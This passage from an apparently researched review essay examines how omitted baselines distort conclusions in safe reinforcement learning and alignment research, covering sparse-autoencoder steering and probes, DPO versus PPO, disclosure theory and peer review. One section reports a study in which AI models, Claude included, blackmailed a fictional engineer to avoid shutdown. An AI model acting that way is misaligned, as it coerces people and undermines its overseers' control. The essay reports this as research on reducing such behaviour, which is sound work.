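| Simple update | 42.43 ± 5.25 | 9.61 ± 2.43 | 41.80 ± 10.25 | 19.94 ± 7.73 |
| PID control | 41.30 ± 5.06 | 4.10 ± 4.02 | 46.10 ± 0.96 | 23.37 ± 6.63 |

All six averages are within their limits. PID control has the lowest return at a limit of 10 and the highest at 25, so an author who wanted to recommend it could truthfully report only the results at the looser limit.

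The ranges overlap, however. For two methods with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and ten runs each, the standard error of the gap between their means is

√(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

At a limit of 25, PID control beats the fixed multiplier by 0.94 in return, with a standard error of 0.45. That gap is 2.08 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 2.10 for ten runs each. Every other gap in return, at either limit, is less than 1.4 standard errors. The order in the table changes, but ten runs each aren't enough to establish a change in the true order.

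Much of this may be luck. A looser limit can't lower the best achievable return, because every policy that meets a limit of 10 also meets a limit of 25. Yet the simple update earned slightly less at 25 than at 10, with a standard deviation twice as large. A few bad runs probably pulled its average down.

The fixed multiplier isn't a reliable upper bound either. Spoor and colleagues chose it to give a cost near 25, but the agent's cost was only 4.75. They attribute the mismatch to the smoothing of their map, so a better choice of multiplier might have produced a higher return. Still, the fixed multiplier came within about 2% of PID control's return at a fifth of the cost, which some engineers would prefer.

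The other tasks follow a similar pattern. The next table shows the method with the highest mean return among those whose mean cost was within the limit. The limits were 10 and 25 for the point robot, and 25 and 400 for the others.

| Task | Winner at the lower limit | Winner at the higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | Fixed multiplier | PID control |
| Point, goal | Simple update | None within the limit |
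| Point, button | Simple update | PID control |
| Point, push | Simple update | PID control |
| Hopper | Simple update | PID control |
| Walker | Simple update | Simple update |
| Half-cheetah | PID control | Fixed multiplier |
| Ant | PID control | Simple update |

Seven tasks have a winner at both limits, and the winner changes on six of them. Chance alone could produce a similar result. If the three methods were equally good and each winner were random, the winner would change on between four and five of the seven tasks on average, and on six or more about a quarter of the time.

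Luck also affects which method wins, because the comparison applies a strict cut-off to a noisy average. On the box-pushing task at the lower limit, PID control had three times the return of the simple update, but it lost because its mean cost was 10.68 and the limit was 10. That difference is smaller than the standard error of the mean cost. The results therefore support Spoor and colleagues' advice to test several limits, but they don't establish that PID control suits loose limits and the simple update suits strict ones.

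### Whether PID control had a fair test

Spoor and colleagues ran PID control with only one group of settings and list this as a limitation. They say these settings are the most common in practice, but they seem too slow for at least one of the paper's tasks.

Under the simple update, the multiplier rises by 0.035 for each unit of cost above the limit. PID control relies mainly on a running total of past violations, which it multiplies by 0.0001. If an agent exceeds its limit by 10, one round of the simple update raises the multiplier by 0.35, but PID control's running total raises it by only about 0.001.

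On the task of driving to goals with a cost limit of 10, the required multiplier was 4.67, according to the map of fixed multipliers. Both methods started with a multiplier of 1 and trained for 1,750 rounds. To raise it by 3.67, PID control would have needed a total violation of 36,700, or an average of about 21 per round. It ended training with a cost of 27.47, about 17 above the limit. Its running total keeps growing while the agent is over the limit, so the multiplier was probably still rising when training stopped.

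This calculation is rough because the software also smooths its measurements, but it means PID control's large violation on this task may reflect its settings more than the method. Testing a few larger values would have taken little compute compared with the 250 runs per task used for the fixed multipliers.

SafePO's results also leave it unclear whether PID control improves safety. Ji and colleagues conclude that it does, because its agents fell into the most unsafe range less often during training. But in their final results on the 20 navigation tasks, PID control exceeded the limit on 11, while the simple update exceeded it on six.

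Choosing a fixed multiplier takes as much care. For a cost limit of 25, the best multiplier ranged from 0.73 to 4.33 across the eight tasks. If a paper uses one hand-set penalty for all its tasks, that baseline will therefore be poorly tuned on some of them.

### Practice in 2026

None of these studies counted how many current safe RL papers include a tuned Lagrangian baseline or more than one cost limit. Spoor and colleagues write that researchers often set the limit arbitrarily, without checking how restrictive it is. They recommend at least two limits per task, one where tightening the limit would sharply reduce the return and one where tightening it would make little difference. For the circle task they suggest 20 and 150, which are not the limits they tested.

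The HASARD and EigenSafe papers of 2025 show that a reader can't assume a recent paper includes a well-tuned Lagrangian baseline. Even the careful study by Spoor and colleagues tried only one learning rate for the simple update, and its main results cover only PPO. In a small extra test with Lagrangian SAC on the circle task, the trade-off between return and cost had a different shape.

Achiam and colleagues used one limit per task, Ray and colleagues used 25 throughout, and Zhao and colleagues used zero. None of them tested whether the ranking of CPO and Lagrangian methods changes with the limit. Lack of computing time is a weak excuse for omitting this test. At Spoor and colleagues' rate of 23 core-hours per run, testing a second limit on three methods, with ten runs each, would take 690 core-hours per task, or less than two days on a 16-core machine.

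### Which omissions mattered

The clearest reversal came from new tasks, not from adding an omitted method. The 2017 CPO paper included a fair comparison with a Lagrangian method, and its result may well hold for the five tasks it used. But the claim that CPO enforces constraints better did not hold on Safety Gym's navigation tasks. Readers who checked the paper for missing competitors would have found nothing wrong, because its weakness was that it based a general claim on a narrow range of tasks.

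The effect of leaving out other code bases depends on the task. Ji and colleagues ran four navigation tasks in three code bases, and CPO was less safe in all three, so a reader who saw only one version would have reached the right conclusion. On the speed-limit tasks, a single version could mislead because the ranking changed with the code base. Leaving out a second cost limit or a wider search over PID settings also makes a ranking uncertain, but Spoor and colleagues' results are too noisy to establish that either omission reverses it.

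Some omissions didn't affect the result. Spoor and colleagues left out CPO, but they were studying how to set a Lagrangian multiplier, and CPO's score is irrelevant to that question. Zhao and colleagues considered only methods that work without a model of the environment, because these rely on fewer assumptions. That restriction doesn't affect how CPO ranks against Lagrangian methods, because neither needs a model. The EigenSafe paper's omission of Lagrangian SAC is harder to judge, because Lagrangian SAC's score could change the paper's conclusion.

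## Whether the missing comparison changes the result in alignment research

In alignment research, the missing comparison has often been with a very simple method, such as a written instruction or a basic classifier. The best-documented case is sparse autoencoders, which by early 2025 had been one of the most popular interpretability tools for about a year and a half. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post from that time, says that few studies had rigorously compared them with standard baselines. Several groups ran such comparisons in 2025, and defenders of the method replied.

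A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms that list layer by layer. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each pattern d is a feature, z is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. For any given word, nearly all z values are zero. Researchers train the dictionary without labels, and usually have another language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it. They hope the features match concepts a person would recognise. If they do, researchers could steer the model by raising a feature's z, or detect a concept by reading z.

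### Steering with a feature or with a sentence

*AxBench*, from a group at Stanford, tested steering on two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and with 9 billion parameters. For each test, the group took 500 concepts from the descriptions of the autoencoders' own features. A method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The overall score was

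score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with full marks on two measures and 1 on the third scores 1.5, but a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. So a method can't win by making the model repeat the concept endlessly.

For prompting, the group had a language model write an instruction to mention the concept, then put it before the user's request. For steering, they tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that did best on half the instructions, and scored it on the other half. Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA 0.615 and autoencoders 0.165. Difference-in-means, a cruder kind of steering, also did better than autoencoders, at 0.239. It subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and adds the result to the model's activations.

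Difference-in-means and LoRA learned from labelled examples of each concept, while the autoencoders' features came only with a description. The Stanford group therefore also tried choosing features with the labelled examples. This made the autoencoders much better at detecting the concept, but their steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. Evidently, a feature that detects a concept doesn't always make the model write about it.

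Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, based a remedy on this distinction. One feature was active on the word "primary", and raising it sharply made the model repeat "school". Raising another, linked to hair, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. To tell such features apart, they raised each one after the neutral words "In my experience," checked whether related words became more likely, and dropped the features that failed. The table gives the scores for the larger model at two layers.

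| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, reply, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, reply, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filter nearly doubles the autoencoder's score at layer 20. At layer 31, however, most of the improvement on the original test came before any filtering, so some other difference in the set-up must explain it. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because dropping a feature drops its concept too. The autoencoder is therefore scored only on the concepts that remain, while the published scores for prompting and LoRA cover all 500. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, and Arad and colleagues didn't rescore prompting or LoRA on them.

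The reply by Jørgensen and Hansen, whose autoencoders came close to LoRA's score, has a similar weakness. They matched features to the tags that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums and kept the best 50 matches, but they didn't run LoRA on these new concepts. Its score came from the original ones. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels more easily, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that the original test was unfair because it used one steering strength for all features, but *AxBench* describes choosing the strength separately for each concept.

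Autoencoders still perform worse than prompting in both replies. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is good if the question is whether a feature represents a concept. It matters little to someone who wants to control a model's output, because that person can write a prompt.

The claim that prompting steers these models better therefore still holds, but the gap is smaller than first reported. On the larger model, prompting scored between five and eight times as high as autoencoders in the first test, and about twice as high after the filter. The Stanford group had partly blamed the autoencoders' low score on poor feature descriptions. Feature selection may still have room to improve, since *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that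 the usual way of picking the top-scoring features is suboptimal.

The prompt baseline gets more attention in newer steering papers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) always includes it, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which designs steering to mimic prompting, underlines the results that outperform a prompt. Readers of either paper can quickly see whether steering improves on prompting enough to justify the added complexity.

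### Detecting a concept with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about the text, for example whether the user wants help with a crime. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. In 2024 a group at Anthropic reported that probes trained on an autoencoder's features, instead of on the activations themselves, slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset.

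Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoder probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They tried five kinds of ordinary probe, with ten settings each. For the autoencoder probes, they used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

Kantamneni and colleagues then simulated a researcher who picks the best probe on validation data before seeing the test results. Adding autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score, and the researcher would have picked one on 14 of the 113 tasks. Autoencoder probes also brought no meaningful benefit when training examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, which were the conditions where Kantamneni and colleagues had expected them to help.

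Some features were also narrower than they looked. One detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where the score is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64.

To find out why Anthropic's result had differed, the researchers copied one part of its design. Their own probes read only the last word or word fragment of a text, while Anthropic's autoencoder probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When their autoencoder probes did the same, they beat ordinary last-word probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The researchers then gave the ordinary probes a suitable way to read the whole text, and the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%, which means more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a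 weak baseline.

These percentages are probably based on few datasets. The paper reports a sample of 60 for this test, but the percentages are consistent with 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The direction of the result is clear, but the exact rates could easily change with another sample.

The missing baseline also doesn't explain every positive result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, compares this paper with one in which autoencoder classifiers beat last-word baselines. Both papers had examined ways of combining information from the whole text, so that step alone can't account for their disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that resolving it would require a comparison using the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

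In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a second negative result, on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on datasets and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen. Some test requests only looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a dangerous sentence in capitals.

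A linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations. Its score hardly changed on familiar data but fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar data. This suggests the autoencoder had discarded some of the information a probe needs to generalise. The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders lower priority.

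However, the linear probe presumably benefited from the team's work with the autoencoder. While inspecting the autoencoder's features, the team noticed that one for question marks separated harmless requests from harmful ones, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main test. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes can also reveal such faults. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

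Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the DeepMind experiment had tested. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts need not generalise better than one that uses many. He thought a fairer test would let people read the feature descriptions and exclude features that looked irrelevant. Nanda replied that the team had changed direction because of several failures, and that a tool has failed at a task people care about if it misses harmful intent that a linear probe finds.

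Both arguments are sound, because they concern different claims. The results are evidence against the claim that current autoencoders make better detectors when labelled examples are available. They provide less evidence about whether autoencoders help researchers find problems they hadn't thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a well-tuned ordinary probe when the target is known, and consider autoencoders more promising for discovery and for comparisons across many questions.

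Marks had also helped develop a way to use autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without labelled examples of gender. Later work showed that deleting gendered words did well on the same task. Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected and that this weakened the case that the method would work on harder ones. The result still supports the claim that the method can remove a known bias without such labels, but it is no longer evidence that the task needed an interpretability tool.

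### An older dispute: learning from preferences

An earlier argument concerned how to train language models on human preferences, which usually come as pairs of answers with one marked as better. In the older approach, developers train a reward model to predict these preferences and then use PPO to increase the predicted reward. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, omits the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. For each pair it minimises

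−log σ( β·log[π(better)/π_ref(better)] − β·log[π(worse)/π_ref(worse)] )

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability the reference model assigns to it, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a small counterexample with three possible answers. Suppose the only preference in the data is for the first answer over the second, and the reference model never gives the third. DPO can minimize its loss by giving the three answers probabilities of 10%, 0% and 90%, because the loss is at its lowest once the second answer has a probability of zero, and the third answer isn't in the formula. PPO would give the first answer every time, because its penalty rules out answers that the reference model never gives.

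This proves that DPO can fail in a way PPO would not, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice, where a language model gives almost every answer at least a tiny probability.

DPO has since become a common choice. When Chen and colleagues had AI agents devise methods against power seeking in 2026, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. On two other faults, the agents switched from training on example answers to preference optimisation once it scored higher. These runs support preference optimisation over training on example answers for those faults, but they didn't compare DPO with PPO. The counterexample's warning still applies, but neither it nor the agents' choices show that DPO or PPO is better in general.

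### Two papers that made the comparison

In earlier tests, models including Anthropic's Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in. This reduced misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to only 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

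Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour, and training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on it. If the paper had reported only these tests, readers could reasonably have concluded that the problem was almost solved. The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This training used about 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) instead of 85 million, yet it matched the best test result and did best overall on the audit.

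The comparison between the two kinds of data is harder to interpret than the comparison between test and audit. Claude rewrote every answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no special training. The paper describes no such rewriting for the data that resembled the test, so the advantage of the advice data may come largely from better answers.

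This objection doesn't refute the claim most useful to other researchers, that a model can score well on a safety test after training on similar cases and still misbehave elsewhere. A paper that reports only the test score therefore leaves out an important comparison. How well the advice data would work in other companies' models is uncertain, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training that they haven't documented.

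In their August 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues used 28 people as the baseline for their AI agents. These participants had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. But Chen and colleagues say the participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, because those at frontier laboratories may have greater incentives, resources and time.

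The scoring rule made the humans' lack of feedback more damaging. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five tests:

score = (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ)^(1/n)

An idea that closes 40% of the gap to a perfect result on three tests but changes nothing on a fourth scores zero overall. An agent could see that zero and try something else, but a human participant couldn't. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to outscore the best human idea, and by then they had the results of earlier attempts to learn from.

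In a second experiment, the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and agents in both groups could use feedback to revise their methods. The two groups performed about equally well. This comparison is fairer, but it only tests whether a human idea gives an agent a better start.

Even without the missing comparison, the claim that agents can find useful training methods is well supported, because their top methods beat the untrained model on unseen tests for all ten faults. The claim that the agents beat experienced researchers holds only when the researchers submit an idea and never see a result. Readers can work this out because the paper describes the conditions for both the agents and the researchers.

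### Why comparisons are harder in alignment research

Some of the most informative baselines exist only inside companies. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, had an agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, and the released model scored 72%. Hardly anyone outside the company could have run that comparison, because it required an unreleased version of a closed model.

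Researchers who need access to a model's activations use open models. *AxBench* used Gemma 2 because suitable autoencoders already existed for it, and both probing studies relied mainly on the same family. All the evidence therefore comes from models that are small and old by the standards of 2026. It's a reasonable guide to how autoencoders compare with simple methods on those models, but readers can't assume the gaps are the same in a current frontier model.

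Unpublished data can also keep researchers from checking a result. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't obtain the dataset behind Anthropic's positive result, so they couldn't check whether it was one of the few on which autoencoders do better. A model may also behave differently on a test if its training data described that test. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished their initial training before the blackmail scenario became public. Outside researchers often can't check for such exposure in a closed model, or even in the tools they use. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't know whether the autoencoders they tested had been trained on text from Stack Exchange, the source of their labels.

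Alignment researchers also have no agreed benchmark. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) lists separate steering benchmarks for concepts, personas, languages and safety trade-offs, and notes that none directly tests whether a method stays reliable at one fixed setting. Researchers can therefore pick a benchmark that suits their method without breaking any rule.

Results can vary widely even within one task. In one study that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, a method for classifying sentiment gained 37 points with one wording of the prompt and 3 with another. A language model that grades answers can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found that theirs gave several answers a zero for the intended topic even though they clearly contained it.

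Existence claims about autoencoders, like those about scheming, need a control more than a comparison with rival methods. A researcher who claims that autoencoders find meaningful features in a trained model needs to know how the same procedure would score on a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* ran that control on language models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders' features scored about as high for interpretability as those from trained models. A high score alone therefore can't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned, even if the autoencoder outscores every rival method.

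## Whether reviewers and other readers allow for what is missing

An omitted comparison does little harm if readers notice it and lower their confidence in the new method enough. Reviewers often notice such omissions. Most of the evidence on whether people then lower their confidence enough comes from experiments outside AI. In those experiments, people become more sceptical when evidence is missing, but usually not sceptical enough.

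### What reviewers notice

Conference reviews are the best record of what expert readers notice, and ICLR publishes all its reviews, including those of rejected papers. For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues collected more than 74,000 reviews of about 19,000 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences. For a sample of 4,000 papers, they had the language model GPT-4o label each strength and weakness a reviewer mentioned. Its labels matched human labels 84% of the time in a check on a small set of papers.

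Reviewers' most common complaints about experiments were insufficient or weak baselines, too few datasets, too little detail for another group to repeat the work, and missing ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. Weak baselines came up especially in reviews that gave low scores. When Kargaran and colleagues tried to predict a review's score from its contents, complaints about experiments were the second most useful predictor, after complaints about novelty.

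GPT-4o could also label a comparison as unfair because the authors had tuned only their own method. Kargaran and colleagues don't list this among the most frequent complaints. Uneven tuning may be rarer than the other problems, or reviewers may miss it because poor tuning is hard to notice.

These counts don't show how many gaps reviewers miss, because nobody searched the 4,000 papers for omissions that no reviewer had raised. They also don't distinguish requests for essential comparisons from requests made out of habit. Some older evidence suggests that gaps get through review. Király and colleagues found no comparison with a state-of-the-art method in 55 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2017. The reviewers either didn't notice the omissions or didn't think they mattered enough to reject the papers.

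### When authors reply

ICLR reviewers can change their scores after authors reply, but 81% of scores stayed the same in 2024 and 75% did in 2025. Nearly all the changes were increases. Kargaran and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the replies and found that those with evidence tended to go with score increases, while vague or evasive ones tended to go with unchanged scores.

The researchers stress that this is a correlation. Authors of better papers probably have more evidence to offer, so the paper's quality could explain both the good reply and the higher score. A reviewer's starting score and the other reviewers' scores predicted score changes better than anything the authors wrote. Replies that simply agreed or disagreed, with no justification, were associated with score increases almost as strongly as replies with evidence (coefficients of 0.19 and 0.23, each with a spread of about 0.1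 between repeated runs of the analysis). This is another reason to be cautious about concluding that the content of a reply causes the increase.

The labels are also too coarse to show whether reviewers accept good reasons for an omission. An author who runs the missing baseline and one who cites earlier work to explain why it can't be run both count as giving evidence. The instructions to GPT-4o define one form of evasion as playing down the importance of the reviewer's point, so an author who correctly replies that a comparison has no bearing on the paper's claim could get the same label as one who dodges the criticism.

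### Language models as reviewers

Language models now also write reviews, and they ask for baselines more than people do. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. A third of the papers had been accepted as talks, a third had been accepted as posters, and a third had been rejected. The researchers grouped the criticisms into 14 themes by similarity of wording. Weak comparison with baselines was a particularly common criticism in the models' reviews, while human reviewers more often complained that a paper had not analysed its computing requirements.

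All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, so their judgments weren't arbitrary. But a larger number of complaints about baselines doesn't prove better detection, because "compare with more baselines" is a safe criticism of almost any paper. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez didn't check whether the baselines that the models listed as missing would have changed a result, or could have been run. They had switched off web search to keep the models from finding the conference's decisions, so a model could name only competitors from its training data.

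Earlier model reviewers had the opposite problem. *MARG* (2024) describes a system in which several language models review a paper together. In early tests, a model could spot some bad experiments but struggled to identify missing ones. To fix this, the developers gave another model the paper's main claims and told it to design good experiments to test them. The system then compared that list with the experiments in the paper.

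A human reader can use the same trick by taking a minute, before looking at the results table, to write down which comparisons the abstract's claim would need. A reader who starts with the table will mostly think about the methods in it.

Newer instructions for AI reviewers are also meant to separate important gaps from unimportant ones. The rubric in *PaperCritic* (2026) counts a missing baseline as a soundness problem if it weakens a claim about performance, but doesn't count complaints that are purely about the completeness of the bibliography. Some conference guidelines for human reviewers make the same distinction.

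### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have a standard argument that rational readers should assume the worst when an author withholds a result. Suppose an author has compared a method with a strong rival, and the result is one of five grades from A (a clear win) to E (a clear loss). The author may report the grade or keep quiet, but can't lie about it. An author with an A will report it. Readers can then infer that a silent author has a B at best, so an author with a B does better to report it than to be grouped with those who have a C, D or E. The same reasoning then applies to a C, and then to a D. Only an author with an E has nothing to gain from reporting it, so readers should assume that every silent author has an E.

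In economics this is called the unraveling principle. If it held for machine learning papers, omitted comparisons would mislead nobody, and authors would have no reason to omit any except their worst. But the principle requires readers to know that the author has a result. Models going back to the accounting theorist Ronald Dye in 1985 explain why authors can still withhold bad results when readers are unsure of that. Readers can't tell an author who ran the comparison and lost from one who never ran it, so the author who lost can omit the result without readers assuming the worst.

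This is why the reason for leaving out a comparison matters so much. If some comparisons really are infeasible, a missing one should lower a reader's estimate of the result, but not to the worst possible value. How far the estimate should fall depends on how often authors drop results they don't like.

### How far confidence should fall

Suppose a new method has a 50% chance of being better than the strongest baseline, and 30% of comparisons with that baseline are infeasible, regardless of which method would have won. Suppose also that authors run every feasible comparison, always report the ones their method wins, and leave out 60% of the ones it loses.

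A reader who finds the comparison missing should work out how often that happens in each case:

method better, comparison missing: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

method not better, comparison missing: 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.36

The chance that the method is better is therefore 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.36), or about 29%. The reader began at 50%, so the omission alone should lower their confidence by about 21 percentage points.

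The same assumptions produce baseline selection bias. The new methods are better in only half of all possible comparisons. Published wins make up 35% of all possible comparisons and published losses make up 14%, so about 71% of published comparisons are wins.

If the reader can verify that the comparison was infeasible, the chance goes back to 50%, because infeasibility had nothing to do with the result. A valid reason removes the suspicion, but the reader still knows no more about which method is better than before opening the paper.

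Readers learn much less from a reason they can't check. If every author who drops a losing comparison says it was infeasible, the explanation leaves the chance at 29%. If readers can instead catch half of the false explanations, for example by finding public code for the excluded method, an explanation that passes the check raises the chance to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.105), or 37%.

For other drop rates, let f be the share of comparisons that are infeasible and r the share of feasible losses that authors drop. With even odds at the start,

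P(better | missing) = f / (2f + (1 − f) · r)

The table keeps f at 30% and changes r.

| Feasible losses that authors drop | Chance that the method is better if the comparison is missing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 40% | 34% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 100% | 23% |

Most of the fall comes early. A reader who guesses that authors leave out 60% of the comparisons they lost, when they actually leave out all of them, is off by six points. A reader who assumes that authors never leave out a loss can be off by 27. So readers don't need to know precisely how selective authors are, and mainly need to avoid assuming that they aren't selective at all.

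The share of infeasible comparisons matters at least as much. With r at 60%, the chance is 44% if seven in ten comparisons are infeasible, but only 7% if one in twenty is. Libraries such as OmniSafe contain many of the standard safe RL methods, so leaving out a comparison in that field should usually reduce an author's credibility more than omitting a baseline that exists only inside a company.

The example assumes that authors never leave out a comparison they win, which is harsh. Some probably do, as with the results missing from the JIRL paper. If authors also drop 10% of the feasible comparisons they win, the 29% rises to 34%. Nobody has measured any of these rates for safety papers, so the example can show which way confidence should move and what it depends on, but not a number for a real paper.

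### Experiments on silence

Experiments in economics have tested whether people allow for missing information. None involved AI or scientific papers, and the participants had no specialist knowledge to draw on.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

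Authors usually leave one comparison out of a table that contains several others. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment closer to this situation, in which senders had either one or two attributes they could disclose. Senders with two disclosed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they revealed only one. Receivers didn't become more suspicious. If readers of papers behave similarly, seeing four baselines in a table won't make them more likely to wonder about a missing fifth, though some authors may include the fifth because they fear it will.

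In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied hiding a bad result separately from picking the best of many. They recruited 414 students at two New York universities. Each round used either a red or a yellow urn, with equal probability, containing balls marked A to D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. A sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to a receiver, who then stated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accuracy, while senders earned more the higher the receiver's answer. Both knew how many balls the sender had seen and how many the sender could show.

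Students who received no information from the sender lowered their estimate of the chance of red, but not by enough. When senders had one ball and could show it or hide it, they showed it 66% of the time, and receivers who saw nothing overestimated the chance of red by 10 percentage points on average. When there were three balls and the sender could show all of them, the overestimate was 15 points.

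When senders had 10 or 50 balls and could show only one or three, they almost always showed as many as they could and mostly chose the best. Receivers who saw the maximum number of balls overestimated the chance of red by 10 to 12 points in three of the four versions. In the fourth, the error was about 5 points, which could be due to chance. These errors were about as large as those receivers made when senders stayed silent, but they did more harm overall because they occurred in nearly every round.

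How much a receiver should infer from a single A depends on how many balls the sender drew. If it's the only ball drawn, a red urn is about 82% likely, and 82% was also the students' average answer. If the sender picked it from 50 balls, it is almost no evidence of the urn's colour, because more than 99% of such draws from the yellow urn also contain an A. If all senders showed their best ball, the right answer would be close to 50%, but the students' average was 64%. Some senders didn't show misleading balls, so an A was slightly better evidence than this calculation implies, but receivers in that version of the game were still about 10 points too optimistic on average.

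The students became more sceptical when senders had more balls to choose from, but by only 64% to 80% as much as they should have, depending on the version. A reader who made two-thirds of the adjustment in the worked example would end up at about 36% instead of 29%. That error is much smaller than the error from ignoring the omission, but it would add up over a whole literature.

Readers of papers have a harder task than these students. The students always knew how many balls the sender had, but readers rarely know how many baselines, tasks or cost limits the authors tried. The students also learned the truth after every round, and the analysis uses only the second half of each session, after 15 rounds of practice. Readers of a safety paper get such feedback only if somebody later runs the missing comparison. But researchers know their field and some of the people in it, and they have more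 at stake than a few dollars.

A minority of senders in the experiment, 9% in one version and 17% in another, regularly refused to show balls that would mislead, although they couldn't be caught lying because every ball was real. They earned less than senders who always showed their best balls. Some authors may be similarly unwilling to mislead, but reporting the comparisons they lose may make their papers harder to publish.

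### A trial with doctors

Medical researchers have gone further and tested professional readers on real abstracts. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) studied spin, reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results support. They took published cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose abstracts had spin in the conclusion. They rewrote the abstracts without spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one of the two versions. The clinicians had run trials, written trial reports or reviewed grants, so few readers would be more expert. This trial, known as SPIIN, is again evidence from outside AI.

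The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average ratings, all on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Question | With spin | Without spin |
|---|---|---|
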